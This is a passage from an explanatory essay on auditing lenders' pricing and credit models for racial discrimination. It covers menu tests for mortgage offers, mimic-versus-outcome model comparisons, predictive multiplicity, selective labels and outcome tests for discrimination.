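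The menus were equal throughout, and each group pays half a point on average, but the Black borrowers' average rate is 6.25 basis points higher. An auditor who compares averages will see discrimination. So will one who compares rates among people who paid one point, since the white borrower got 4.25% and the Black borrower 4.375%. But an auditor who compares points among people with the same rate will find no gap, because both borrowers at 4.5% paid no points.

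Zhang and Willen found the same contradiction in real FHA loans. Black and white borrowers with the same interest rate paid similar points, as Bhutta and Hizmo had found, but Black borrowers had higher rates than white borrowers who paid the same points. The 2022 article by Bartlett and colleagues also compared points at a given rate, so the same criticism applies to it.

Bhutta and Hizmo's averages also suggest that the offset may be incomplete. On nearly all the FHA rate sheets that Zhang and Willen examined, one point lowered the rate by 3 to 25 basis points. At those prices, 0.08 points would account for at most 2 of the 3 basis points. But this is another comparison of averages, which can mislead, as the invented example shows.

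### A test of whether the menus differ

Zhang and Willen therefore ask whether equal menus could have produced the choices in the data. If both groups faced the same menus, they should be able to pair every Black borrower with a white borrower whose choice could have come from the same menu. Two choices can share a menu only if the one with more points has a rate that is lower by a plausible amount. For conforming mortgages, the kind that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy, Zhang and Willen allow a rate reduction of 12.5 to 25 basis points per point, a range that covers 94% of the rate sheets they checked.

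The invented borrowers pass this test. One point lowered the rate by 25 basis points on Monday and by 12.5 on Friday, so each day's borrowers can form a pair. Suppose instead that the lender had given Friday's white borrower a discount, so that he paid 4.25% with no points. That option is better than what either Black borrower chose, so neither choice could have come from a menu that included it. One Black borrower can still pair with Monday's white borrower, but the other has no partner. The test statistic is the smallest possible share of borrowers left unpaired, which here is 50%.

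A second measure puts a minimum value on the difference. If a Black borrower pays rate r₁ and y₁ points, and a white borrower pays r₂ and y₂, the Black borrower would accept a rate increase of at least w in exchange for the white borrower's menu:

w = r₁ − r₂ + a × max(y₁ − y₂, 0) + b × min(y₁ − y₂, 0)

Here a and b are the smallest and largest rate reductions that one point can buy, 12.5 and 25 basis points. Suppose she pays 4.625% with half a point and he pays 4.5% with none. Her rate is 12.5 basis points higher, and half a point on his menu would have lowered his rate by at least another 6.25, so w is 18.75. If she had instead received half a point from the lender, that could explain the whole difference, so w would be zero. Zhang and Willen average w over the pairings that make it as small as possible, so their estimate is cautious.

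They applied both measures to home-purchase loans from 2018 and 2019. They matched each minority borrower to a white borrower with the same lender, county and month, and in the same bands of loan amount, credit score and loan-to-value ratio. This produced 6,398 Black–white pairs and 14,758 Hispanic–white pairs for conforming loans, and 4,711 Black–white pairs and 6,156 Hispanic–white pairs for FHA loans.

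| Compared with matched white borrowers | Black, conforming | Hispanic, conforming | Black, FHA | Hispanic, FHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra interest (basis points) | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Extra points, per $100,000 borrowed | $25 | $38 | −$30 | about 0 |
| Borrowers that no pairing could match | 2.7% | 1.6% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Minimum gain from switching menus (basis points) | 1.7 | 1.5 | −1.8 | −0.9 |

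On conforming loans, Black and Hispanic borrowers paid more in both interest and points, and both measures rejected the hypothesis of equal menus. The minimum gain from switching menus is small, about $43 a year on the average conforming loan for a Black borrower, but the true difference could be larger. The evidence is weaker for FHA loans. The unmatched share for Hispanic borrowers is significant only at the 10% level, and the negative figures in the last row mean the method cannot show any gain from switching. This agrees with Bhutta and Hizmo's conclusion but does not prove that FHA menus were equal, because the test can miss real differences.

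The difference in conforming menus was concentrated among people who borrowed 80% of the home's value or less. In that range, Black borrowers would have gained at least 6 to 7 basis points from switching, and Hispanic borrowers at least 5 to 6. Above 80%, the method detected no gain. Zhang and Willen think lenders probably gave more discounts to creditworthy white borrowers during negotiation, but they inferred this by elimination and did not observe any negotiations. The result also held among nonbank lenders, so banks' discounts for existing customers did not explain it. Differences in loan officers' pay did not explain it either.

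Popick (2022), in *Did Minority Applicants Experience Worse Lending Outcomes in the Mortgage Market?*, used 2020 data to model interest rates, points, lender credits and loan costs together. On conventional purchase loans, which have no government insurance, Black borrowers paid 6.1 basis points more in interest than comparable white borrowers, and Hispanic borrowers paid 6.4 more. With the other charges included, the extra cost on a $200,000 loan was $1,583 for Black borrowers and $1,725 for Hispanic borrowers, if the borrower never repays early. On FHA purchase loans, it was $541 and $26 respectively.

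The contrast between conventional and FHA loans supports Zhang and Willen, but Popick's gaps were generally larger at low credit scores, while Zhang and Willen's were clearest among creditworthy borrowers. Popick's data also omit the offers that borrowers turned down, so the objection about menus still applies. Popick warns against reading the estimates as evidence of discrimination, since lenders may use factors missing from the data.

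### Does the lender still bear any risk or cost?

Despite the guarantee, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac can make a lender take back a loan if the paperwork on the borrower's income or the home's value turns out to be false or missing. Bartlett and colleagues consider this risk immaterial after 2008, but the figures they cite stop with loans made in 2010, while their sample runs to 2015. Lenders' overlays suggest that lenders take the risk more seriously. But the risk could explain the racial gap only if it were higher for Black and Hispanic borrowers than for others in the same cell, and Bartlett and colleagues know of no evidence that it is.

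Some large lenders also continue to collect the payments after selling a loan, and they spend more on phone calls and letters when a borrower falls behind. Bartlett and colleagues tested whether these costs explained the gaps by leaving out the 25 largest lenders each year, and the gaps hardly changed. This suggests that collection costs don't explain the gaps, but the test is indirect because it doesn't measure those costs.

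Early repayment is a risk too, because investors lose interest payments when a borrower refinances. But Black and Hispanic borrowers repay early less often, which makes their loans more valuable to investors. A lender that priced this risk accurately would charge them less.

The cost of making a loan is a better candidate explanation for the gap. If processing any loan costs $2,000, that is 1% of a $200,000 loan and 2% of a $100,000 one. To recover the extra 1% through interest, the lender would have to raise the rate on the smaller loan by about 12.5 to 25 basis points, which is more than the gap. The main regression in the 2019 paper does not adjust for loan size. National Mortgage Professional's *Fintech Mortgage Proven To Reduce Racial Bias In Lending* (2021) describes a study by Case Western Reserve University and the American Enterprise Institute that adjusted for it and found little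 or no gap at fintech lenders. Loan size is unlikely to explain Zhang and Willen's result, because they compared loans of similar size.

To allow for costs that differ between lenders and places, Bartlett and colleagues compared borrowers with the same lender in the same county. The gaps fell to 5.2 basis points for purchases and 2.0 for refinancing. They warn that this adjustment could hide discrimination, for instance if a lender opened a branch in a mostly minority county to charge more there. Controlling for lender and county would then introduce included-variable bias.

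An auditor who repeated the study today would also need a more detailed reference. Fannie Mae (2026) publishes separate fee tables for purchases, ordinary refinancing and refinancing that pays out cash, and lists waivers and credits. *Area Median Income-Based Loan-Level Price Adjustment Waiver Determination* (Fannie Mae, 2026) explains that some waivers depend on local median income, so two borrowers with the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio may have different fees. If minority borrowers qualify for waivers more often, an auditor who ignores the waivers will underestimate any overcharge. Since September 2026, Fannie Mae (2026) has also let all its approved lenders use a second credit score, VantageScore 4.0, so the auditor has to know which score the lender used. *Pulte nears LLPA fee tweaks as GSE margin shifts loom* (Sinnock, 2026) reported in August that the companies' regulator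 was considering changes to some of the fees.

### The premise in dispute

Bhutta and Hizmo, like Zhang and Willen, largely accept that guarantees and insurance remove credit risk from the lender. They question a premise missing from the list, that the rate a borrower ends up with shows the price the lender offered. This premise looks unsafe for FHA loans, because much of the gap in rates may come from borrowers' choices. For conforming loans, Zhang and Willen's test provides good evidence that the offers themselves differed, at least in 2018 and 2019, though the difference they can prove is much smaller than 7.9 basis points.

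Better data on offers would help more than another regression on completed loans. Zhang and Willen suggest collecting the menus that borrowers of different races receive, perhaps by sending matched testers to lenders. An auditor with access to a lender's pricing system could compare the stored offers directly, but would also need a record of any discount a loan officer agreed to afterwards.

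## Can the auditor build a reference from lending data?

The underwriting software and the fee table exist because government-backed programmes support many US mortgages. Personal loans and credit cards usually have no such outside standard, so their auditor may have to build a reference from records of who repaid. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to do this for an auditor who cannot run the lender's model. The auditor works from a file of past loans that gives facts about each borrower, the lender's risk score, and whether the borrower defaulted.

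### Two models of the same form

The auditor fits two models to the file. The mimic model predicts the lender's score, and the outcome model, which serves as the reference, predicts default. If the lender's score predicts default well, the two models should be similar. Where they differ, the lender may be giving some fact more or less weight than the repayment record supports.

To fit the mimic model, the auditor looks for the version with the smallest average squared error:

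(1/T) × Σₜ (Sₜ − Ŝₜ)²

T is the number of loans, Sₜ is the lender's score for loan t, and Ŝₜ is the mimic model's estimate of that score. Default is a yes-or-no event, so the outcome model minimises a different quantity, the log loss:

−(1/T) × Σₜ [Oₜ × ln pₜ + (1 − Oₜ) × ln(1 − pₜ)]

Here Oₜ is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if she repaid, and pₜ is the predicted chance of default. When a borrower defaults, the penalty is 2.3 for a model that predicted a 10% chance of default and 0.7 for a model that predicted 50%.

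Both models are sums of separate contributions:

prediction = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

h₀ is a baseline, hᵢ(xᵢ) is the contribution of a single fact such as income, and hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the extra contribution of two facts in combination. The prediction is on the scale of log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. Each single contribution is a curve that the auditor can draw on a graph, and because the contributions simply add up, the auditor can subtract one model's curve from the other's. Two neural networks offer nothing so easy to subtract.

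The auditor first has to put the lender's scores on the same scale as the reference. Tan and colleagues audited Lending Club, an online lender whose loan ratings ran from 2 to 36 in their data. They found the rising curve that best converted each rating into log-odds of default, then fitted the mimic model to the converted ratings. If a lender overstates everyone's risk, this conversion removes the overstatement, so the method can find facts that the lender weighs wrongly but not a score that is too harsh for everyone.

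Suppose renting a home adds 0.30 to the log-odds in the mimic model and 0.10 in the outcome model. The lender's score then overstates renters' risk by 0.20 compared with what their repayment supports. For someone with a 10% chance of default, an extra 0.20 raises the estimate to about 12%.

The difference could be noise, so the auditor refits both models on many subsets of the file and measures how much the two contributions vary. The 95% confidence interval is:

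difference ± 1.96 × √(V₁ + V₂ − 2C)

V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two contributions, and C is their covariance, which is needed because both models were trained on the same borrowers. With standard errors of 0.05 and 0.06 and a covariance of 0.001, the interval for renters runs from 0.07 to 0.33. This excludes zero, so the auditor has a difference between the contributions to explain.

Tan and colleagues first tested the method on scores whose make-up they knew. The Chicago police had released 16 facts about each person they scored for shooting risk, and had said which eight the score used. The mimic model gave weight only to those eight. On a simple published score for weapon possession, it recovered the exact weights of 3, 1 and 1.

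### The Lending Club audit

Nobody outside Lending Club knew what its model looked like. Tan and colleagues fitted the mimic model and the outcome model to loans issued from 2007 to 2011, all of which had ended. The mimic model's typical error was about 2.5 points on the 2-to-36 scale, almost as small as that of a far more complex method. The outcome model did less well, but given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, it rated the defaulter as riskier 69% of the time.

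The most interesting difference between the models involved the year of the loan and whether the borrower had a home mortgage. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than for later ones. This combined effect reached 0.2 in the outcome model, the same size as the invented difference for renters, but was much smaller in the mimic model. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club may have updated its model cautiously, so its ratings lagged behind economic conditions.

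That is a plausible reading, but the comparison is a little unfair to the lender. The outcome model learned from defaults that happened after Lending Club had rated the loans, so nobody in 2007 could have used them. To judge what a lender should have known at the time, an auditor should fit the reference only to defaults recorded before each decision. A reference fitted to later defaults can still show that the ratings were wrong.

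### When the file is missing something

An auditor's file may lack facts that the lender used. Tan and colleagues devised a test for this, which checks whether the mimic model's errors and the outcome model's errors are correlated across loans. Suppose the lender considers how long an applicant has held her job, but the auditor's file omits it. The mimic model will misjudge the lender's score for people who have just changed jobs. If new jobs also predict default, the outcome model will misjudge the same people.

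The correlation was indistinguishable from zero for Lending Club, so the file was probably not missing anything important. The correlation was clearly positive, at 0.10 to 0.13, for COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. No mimic model of any type reproduced COMPAS well. Adding 3,000 people to the data barely helped, and cutting it to 1,000 did little harm, which suggests that the data lacked relevant facts rather than enough cases.

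The test detects a missing fact only if the lender's model uses it and it also predicts default. It can therefore miss a pure proxy, the input a fair-lending auditor would most like to find. Suppose a lender's model uses applicants' colleges, which predict race but not repayment. Leaving college out of the file will make the mimic model fit poorly but won't affect the outcome model, so their errors need not be correlated. A poor fit in the mimic model alone is then the better warning.

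Even with a complete file, a difference between the two curves has several possible causes. Tan and colleagues list some of them. There may be too few people in some group for either model to learn much, as with defendants over 70 in the COMPAS data. The lender's model may be too simple to capture a combination of facts, and some other weight may shift to compensate. Its designers may have kept it simple on purpose where the data are thin. Or a fact missing from the file may interact with one that is present. The method shows the auditor where to look, but the auditor needs other evidence to tell which explanation is right.

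Tan and colleagues also put race and sex into both models, even when the score under audit does not use them. The COMPAS mimic model rated Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the record of reoffending supported. That file was probably missing facts, so the apparent effect of race may reflect those facts instead, which would be omitted-variable bias again. Finding no direct effect of race would be no more conclusive, since the model may still rely on proxies. An auditor can learn more by identifying the inputs that the lender weighs too heavily and checking which group they burden.

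Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, later compared several ways of fitting additive models like these and found that equally accurate models could have different, even contradictory, curves. Models that relied on only a few variables could miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly. They found tree-based models the most trustworthy, which is reassuring because *Distill-and-Compare* used them. An auditor can still guard against artifacts of the fitting procedure by fitting both models in more than one way and reporting only the differences that persist.

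### How complex should the reference be?

An outcome model can be as simple as a straight line or as complex as any model the lender uses, and the choice affects which group the lender appears to favour. The best evidence of this is the mortgage study by Fuster and colleagues, in which switching to machine learning lowered the predicted risk for more white and Asian borrowers than Black and Hispanic borrowers. As Hurlin and colleagues summarise the study, the more flexible models classified loans outside their training data more accurately but widened the gap in interest rates between the groups.

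A more accurate model can widen a gap between racial groups without using or inferring anyone's race. Suppose 300 borrowers fall into three credit score bands, and default rates rise slowly and then steeply as scores fall. A traditional model fits the best straight line to the three rates, while a flexible model follows the actual rates.

| Credit score | Actual default rate | Straight-line estimate | Borrowers in group A | Borrowers in group B |
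|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2% | 1% | 60 | 40 |
| Middle | 4% | 6% | 75 | 25 |
| Low | 12% | 11% | 15 | 85 |

The straight line overestimates risk in the middle band and slightly underestimates it in the other two. Half of group A is in the middle band, but only a sixth of group B, so switching to the flexible model lowers group A's average predicted risk from 4.5% to 4% and raises group B's from 7.5% to 8%. The gap between the groups grows from 3 percentage points to the accurate figure of 4.

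An auditor who used the straight line as the reference would have concluded that the lender's model added a point to the gap in predicted risk. The arithmetic would be correct, but the extra point comes from the reference's error. An auditor can check for this error by fitting a second, more flexible reference to the same inputs. If the added gap disappears, the first reference was too crude.

However, accuracy alone does not make a model a suitable reference, because a flexible model may get some of its accuracy from proxies for race. Fuster and colleagues found little sign of this in their mortgage data, but an auditor who fits a flexible model to richer data could build a proxy into the reference. The auditor would therefore need to repeat their test on the reference.

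### What a good summary can miss

The mimic model summarizes the lender's model, and the auditor chooses it for its small average error. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, show that this can be the wrong aim when a regulator cannot take in a lender's whole model and has to rely on a description that uses a handful of variables. Such a description may match the model well overall but leave out the part the regulator is worried about.

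In a small example, a lender's model adds 10 percentage points to an applicant's predicted risk for a past missed payment and 10 points for a loan from a finance company. Half of all applicants have missed a payment, and a fifth have a finance-company loan. The two facts are unrelated. If the auditor can use only one variable to describe the model, missed payments are the better choice, because they account for 61% of the variation in predicted risk.

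Now suppose missed payments are equally common in two groups of equal size, but 35% of group B and only 5% of group A have finance-company loans. Group B's average predicted risk is 3 points higher, entirely because of those loans. The description based on finance-company loans captures the entire gap, even though it is a worse account of the model as a whole than the description based on missed payments, which shows no gap.

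Blattner and colleagues call a summary of the first kind "agnostic" and one aimed at a suspected harm "targeted". They prove that when the harm is a disparity between groups, the best variables for a targeted summary are the ones that best predict group membership, even if other variables predict default better.

They tested both on the credit files of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's model used 518 variables to predict whether someone would default within two years. The regulator chose five variables for the summary and fixed each one's weight. The lender could then use any model, however complex, whose summary had those weights. The simulated lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%.

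| Lender's model | Approval gap (points) | Gap in average predicted repayment (points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Only five variables | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, agnostic summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |

The targeted summary removed the approval gap between minority borrowers and others, and the model using it still predicted better than the one limited to five variables. But the agnostic summary had already removed most of the gap. The two summaries shared several variables, which may be why their results were similar. Even without an approval gap, predicted repayment still differed by 4 points between the two groups, so a lender that set interest rates from the same predictions might still charge minority borrowers more.

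Their theory also says when a regulator should give up on summaries and insist on a simple model. Let f be the lender's preferred prediction for each applicant and f* the regulator's. Allowing a complex model and checking its summary is better when:

E[(f − f* − s)²] < E[(f* − r)²]

Here s and r are the best available formulas that use only a few variables, and E is the average over applicants. The left side is the part of the disagreement between lender and regulator that a short formula misses. The right side is the accuracy the regulator would lose by replacing the preferred model with a short formula. If the lender and regulator disagree only about finance-company loans, one variable captures the disagreement and the left side is near zero. If their aims differ in hundreds of small ways, a simple model may be safer.

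The regulator in the experiment could dictate the weights, which most auditors cannot do. The experiment also used race inferred from names and addresses, and default records only for people who had received a card. An auditor who can only read a summary can still apply the main lesson by checking how well a mimic model reproduces the lender's scores for each group and adding the variables that best separate the groups.

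The two methods reflect different views of what an audit is for. Tan and colleagues see an advantage in their broad comparison because the auditor need not know in advance what to look for. A targeted summary works only if the auditor already has a suspicion. In practice, the methods suit different stages. The broad comparison can reveal something nobody expected, such as a lagging response to the housing crisis, and the targeted summary can then measure a disparity that the broad comparison obscures.

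### Do commercial explanation tools help?

Lenders often buy software that explains their models and may offer its output to an auditor as evidence. For *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*, FinRegLab and Stanford researchers tested tools from seven companies, and several free ones, on a range of lending models. Nobody knows the true explanation of a complex model, so they compared the tools with one another and with objective benchmarks.

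Even in complex models, some of the tools reliably identified variables that mattered for giving applicants reasons for a denial and for analysing disparities. No tool was best at every task. An auditor should therefore ask which task a lender's tool was tested on, since a tool that is good at explaining a single denial may be poor at explaining a gap between groups.

A second result, more awkward for auditors, comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022). Participating companies listed the ten variables that did most to drive disparities in each model, and two of the responses recommended removing such variables. The resulting models were hardly any fairer and predicted much less accurately, though automated searches for fairer models did better. This is probably because facts in a credit file are so closely related that a model can recover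 most of what it lost from the remaining variables. *Distill-and-Compare* gives the same reason for the failure of leaving out race.

Hurlin and colleagues had more success with a single variable. In a database of retail borrowers, giving every applicant the same value of one well-chosen variable could be enough for a model to pass their tests of fairness between men and women, with little loss of accuracy. They did not retrain the model afterwards, so it could not learn to recover the lost information from other variables. That may explain the different results, though the data and the measures of fairness differed too.

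The two findings mean that a list of "drivers" describes how the present model reaches its scores, but is weak evidence of what would happen if the lender built a new model without those variables. An auditor who tells a lender that finance-company loans cause 3 points of a gap should not promise that removing the variable will narrow the gap by 3 points.

### When equally accurate references disagree

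The most serious difficulty with a fitted reference is that more than one usually fits the data. Predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models disagree about the same person, affects the auditor's models as much as the lender's. Researchers also use the term "Rashomon effect", after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film about conflicting accounts of the same event. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) traces its use in modelling to the statistician Leo Breiman in 2001.

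Suppose a lender has denied 50 of 100 applicants, and an auditor has fitted three references, each correct for 80% of people. The references agree about everyone the lender approved. Each would have approved 12 of the 50 denied applicants, so under each reference, 12 denials broke the rule. However, references 1 and 2 have only seven of those applicants in common. Altogether, 19 of the denied applicants would have been approved by at least one reference, and only five by all three.

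Ambiguity and discrepancy are two standard measures of this disagreement. *An Experimental Study on the Rashomon Effect of Balancing Methods* (2024) defines ambiguity as the share of people about whom at least one competing model disagrees with a chosen baseline model, and discrepancy as the largest share about whom any single competing model disagrees with the baseline. With reference 1 as the baseline, reference 2 disagrees about ten people and reference 3 about eight, with four people in both groups. Ambiguity is therefore 14% and discrepancy is 10%.

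Two references can be equally accurate and still disagree about individual people. When references 1 and 2 disagree about ten people, one of them must be right about each person. If each is right about five, their overall accuracy is the same.

Accuracy limits how often two references can disagree. They can disagree about an applicant only if one of them is wrong, so two references that are each wrong 20% of the time can disagree about at most 40% of applicants. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, derived a bound of this kind for any number of models and compared it with the actual disagreement among models that predict whether prison inmates will reoffend. The models disagreed far less often than the bound allowed, even though their internal weights differed. Lending data might behave differently, but the result is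 a reason to measure the disagreement before assuming that it is severe.

Models can also differ in which variables they rely on, and this matters to an auditor. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a 2020 study of two credit-scoring models that gave identical predictions for everyone in the data, so comparing their decisions could not have told them apart. Gender influenced one model's decisions, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared the ten best models for each of 81 datasets, all within 3% of one another in accuracy. One model could rank a variable as the most important of 20 while another ranked it eleventh.

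Group results can also shift with the choice of model and its settings. When Hurlin and colleagues removed gender from the inputs, most of their credit-scoring models passed the fairness tests, but some highly flexible ones still failed. Whether a model passed depended heavily on its hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. An auditor who picks a reference from such models could make a lender look better or worse through a setting that few readers of the audit would notice.

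The auditor should therefore fix the method for building references before comparing them with the lender's decisions, and then report the result under every reference that is about equally accurate. The invented lender from earlier, with 1,000 applicants, had an approval gap of 30 points. If one fitted reference has a gap of 17 points and another has a gap of 24, the lender's model added between 6 and 13 points, so both references support the claim that it widened the gap. If a third had a gap of 31 points, the auditor could not tell whether the model widened or narrowed it. The auditor should also report how many references there were, how much less accurate than the best one they were allowed to be, and whether they disagreed more about one group than another.

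Claims about individuals need more care. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), which considers the accuracy requirements of the European Union's AI law, recommends reporting how much the models' results conflict for each person. In the example of 50 denials, the five people whom all three references would have approved have the strongest case for having their files reviewed. The 14 whom only one or two references would have approved have a weaker case. The auditor can tell these 14 that their applications were close enough for reasonable models to give different results, but not that the lender was wrong to deny them.

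*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses held-out data to correct conflicting models until they disagree less, with some loss of accuracy. Singh and Castillo found that a simpler policy, giving each person the lowest risk that any of the models assigned, worked well for inmates. A lender willing to accept more defaults could adopt that policy to give borderline applicants the benefit of the doubt. But it would be a misleading reference for an auditor, because it would count all 19 denials against the lender, although each of the three references conflicts with only 12 of them.

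## Do repayment records show whether the model or the rule was right?

An auditor can observe repayment only for people who received a loan, a problem known as selective labels. If the model denies an applicant whom the rule would approve, there is no repayment record to show which was right. In the invented example, the auditor can see whether the 70 loans the lender made against the rule were repaid, but not whether the 90 people it denied against the rule would have repaid.

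Suppose loans are worth making if no more than 10% of them default, and four of the 60 loans made against the rule in group A default. That is 6.7%, so the rule was too strict with those 60 people as a whole. It may not be too strict with everyone it denies, because the model approved only those 60, presumably the safest, of 200 people in group A whom the rule denied. In group B, two of the ten loans made against the rule default, but with so few loans a single default changes the rate by 10 percentage points.

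For the 50 people in group B whom the model denied against the rule, the auditor can only set limits. Suppose 12 of the 150 people in group B whom both the model and the rule approved went on to default. If none of the 50 would have defaulted, the rule's 200 approvals in group B would have produced 12 defaults. If all of them would have defaulted, there would have been 62:

12/200 = 6% ≤ default rate under the rule ≤ 62/200 = 31%

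The model's 160 approvals in group B produced 14 defaults, or 8.75%. The rule's default rate would have been lower than the model's if five or fewer of the 50 had defaulted, and higher if six or more had. The repayment records are consistent with either outcome.

To narrow the range, the auditor has to assume something about the 50. The strongest assumption is that they would have defaulted as often as borrowers with the same recorded characteristics. Statisticians call such outcomes "missing at random". *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that the assumption holds if the lender decides on recorded facts alone, as a fully automated lender does. It fails if staff reject people over something the records omit, such as a court judgment for debt.

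*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also requires overlap to reach a single figure, meaning that applicants of every kind must have some chance of approval. Automated lenders often violate this condition. If the model denies everyone with a certain combination of characteristics, there are no borrowers with that combination to compare them with.

A more cautious auditor can instead assume a limit on how far the default rate of denied applicants might differ from that of similar borrowers, and then calculate the range of results that limit allows. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) describe this method in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*. Suppose the 50 would have defaulted at one to two times the 8% rate of borrowers whom both the model and the rule approved. Then four to eight of them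 would have defaulted, and the rule's default rate would be between 8% and 10%.

The auditor can also calculate the point at which the conclusion changes. Here, the rule stops looking better than the model once the 50 are about 1.4 times as risky as the borrowers. Rambachan and colleagues did this with personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. When they ignored unrecorded differences, a benchmark credit score looked more accurate for high-income applicants than for low-income ones. They then reported how large the unrecorded differences would have to be for that disparity to disappear, and left readers to judge whether that was plausible.

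### Evidence about people the lender denied

The best remedy is for the lender to approve some applicants at random. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, did this with 1,967 applications, and Kozodoi and colleagues obtained the results. Of the randomly approved borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the normal way. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, so these figures imply that roughly 73% to 84% of the people it normally rejected would have fallen behind. Most of its rejections were therefore sound, but roughly a sixth to a quarter of those people would have repaid.

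Kozodoi and colleagues also used the random loans to check some common shortcuts, such as treating every rejected applicant as a defaulter. Given one good borrower and one bad one, a model trained in the ordinary way on accepted applicants rated the bad one as riskier 80% of the time. A model trained with all rejected applicants labelled as bad did so 67% of the time. Their own method of guessing the missing outcomes reached 82%, a modest gain over the ordinary model.

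In a simulation, testing a model only on accepted applicants led to a prediction that 1.4% of the loans it approved would go bad, when the true figure was 21%. If a lender gives an auditor accuracy figures from its existing borrowers, those figures may therefore overstate how well the model would judge everyone who applies.

Random approvals require few assumptions, provided the lender really chooses by lot and offers the usual terms. However, the lender loses money on the bad loans. An auditor can reduce that loss by asking for random approvals only among people whom the rule approves and the model denies. If 200 people from this group received loans and 20 defaulted, the auditor could estimate the group's default rate at between about 6% and 14%.

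Differences in leniency between examiners can serve as a natural experiment. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 100 rule-approved applicants from group B to each of two staff examiners, who decide whether to approve them. The strict examiner approves 75, of whom six default. The lenient examiner approves 90, of whom nine default. Because the two sets of applicants are alike on average, the default rate if everyone were approved must be between 9% and 19%. The lower figure assumes that none of the ten applicants the lenient examiner denied would have defaulted, and the higher figure assumes that all ten would have. The strict examiner's decisions alone would give a range of 6% to 31%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves that bounds based on differences between decision-makers can be made as tight as the data allow.

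The auditor can learn more by assuming that the lenient examiner would approve everyone the strict one would, an assumption economists call monotonicity. The lenient examiner's 15 extra approvals then account for the three extra defaults, so applicants whom only the lenient examiner would approve default 20% of the time. By the 10% standard, the strict examiner was right to deny them.

If a lender has changed its cut-off, the auditor can compare applicants from before and after the change, assuming that neither the applicant pool nor the economy changed at the same time. The comparison is more reliable if the lender randomly assigns applicants to two versions of its model.

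The third source of evidence is other lenders' records. Suppose 20 of the 50 people got a similar loan elsewhere, and three of them defaulted. The rule's default rate in group B would then lie between 7.5% and 22.5%. This assumes that the 20 would have repaid or defaulted on the first lender's loan just as they did on the second's, which is doubtful if the second loan was smaller or more expensive. The records don't show whether the 30 who found no loan would have defaulted, and those people may be the riskiest. Some researchers instead use defaults on other kinds of credit, which also requires assuming how closely the two kinds of default are related.

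Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Fairness in the US Mortgage Market*, searched mortgage records for people who had applied to more than one lender. The records do not identify applicants, so the researchers used software to group near-identical applications. To check the groupings, they looked for pairs in which both applications ended in a loan. Those pairs must have come from two people, because nobody can take out two first mortgages on the same property. They estimate that 92% of their groupings were correct.

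Among people who applied for a mortgage more than once, got one and did not default, more than two-thirds of Black applicants had been denied at least once, compared with about half of white applicants. Black applicants who repaid had been denied about as often as those who defaulted. These figures suggest that lenders were poor at identifying which Black applicants would repay, but do not show that lenders held Black applicants to a higher standard.

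### Why average default rates mislead

The outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed in the 1950s, checks for a double standard using only the outcomes of approved loans. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains that if minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender may be approving only exceptionally qualified minority applicants. The test needs no reference rule and no list of the lender's inputs.

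Its weakness is that a group's default rate is an average over everyone approved, while a double standard affects the people near the cut-off. Suppose a lender predicts risk perfectly and approves everyone whose chance of default is at most 10%. It approves 1,000 people in each of two groups:

| Chance of default | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 200 |
| 6% | 200 | 400 |
| 10% | 100 | 400 |
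| Average | 3.6% | 6.8% |

Both groups face the same cut-off, but group B defaults nearly twice as often because more of its members are close to the cut-off. An auditor who compared average default rates would wrongly conclude that the lender had favoured group B, which is known as the problem of inframarginality.

Comparing average default rates can also hide real discrimination. If the lender lowered group B's cut-off to 6%, it would turn away 400 people who posed the same risk as group A applicants who got loans. Group B's default rate would fall to 4.7%, still higher than group A's, so the averages would still suggest that the lender favoured group B.

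*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) proposes a partial solution that combines repayment rates with approval rates. The test finds discrimination only if the lender approves one group less often than another and that group's borrowers repay more often. With the 6% cut-off, the test would be inconclusive because group B has a lower approval rate but a higher default rate. If the lender approved only members of group B with a 2% risk, the group would have lower approval and default rates than group A, and the test would find discrimination.

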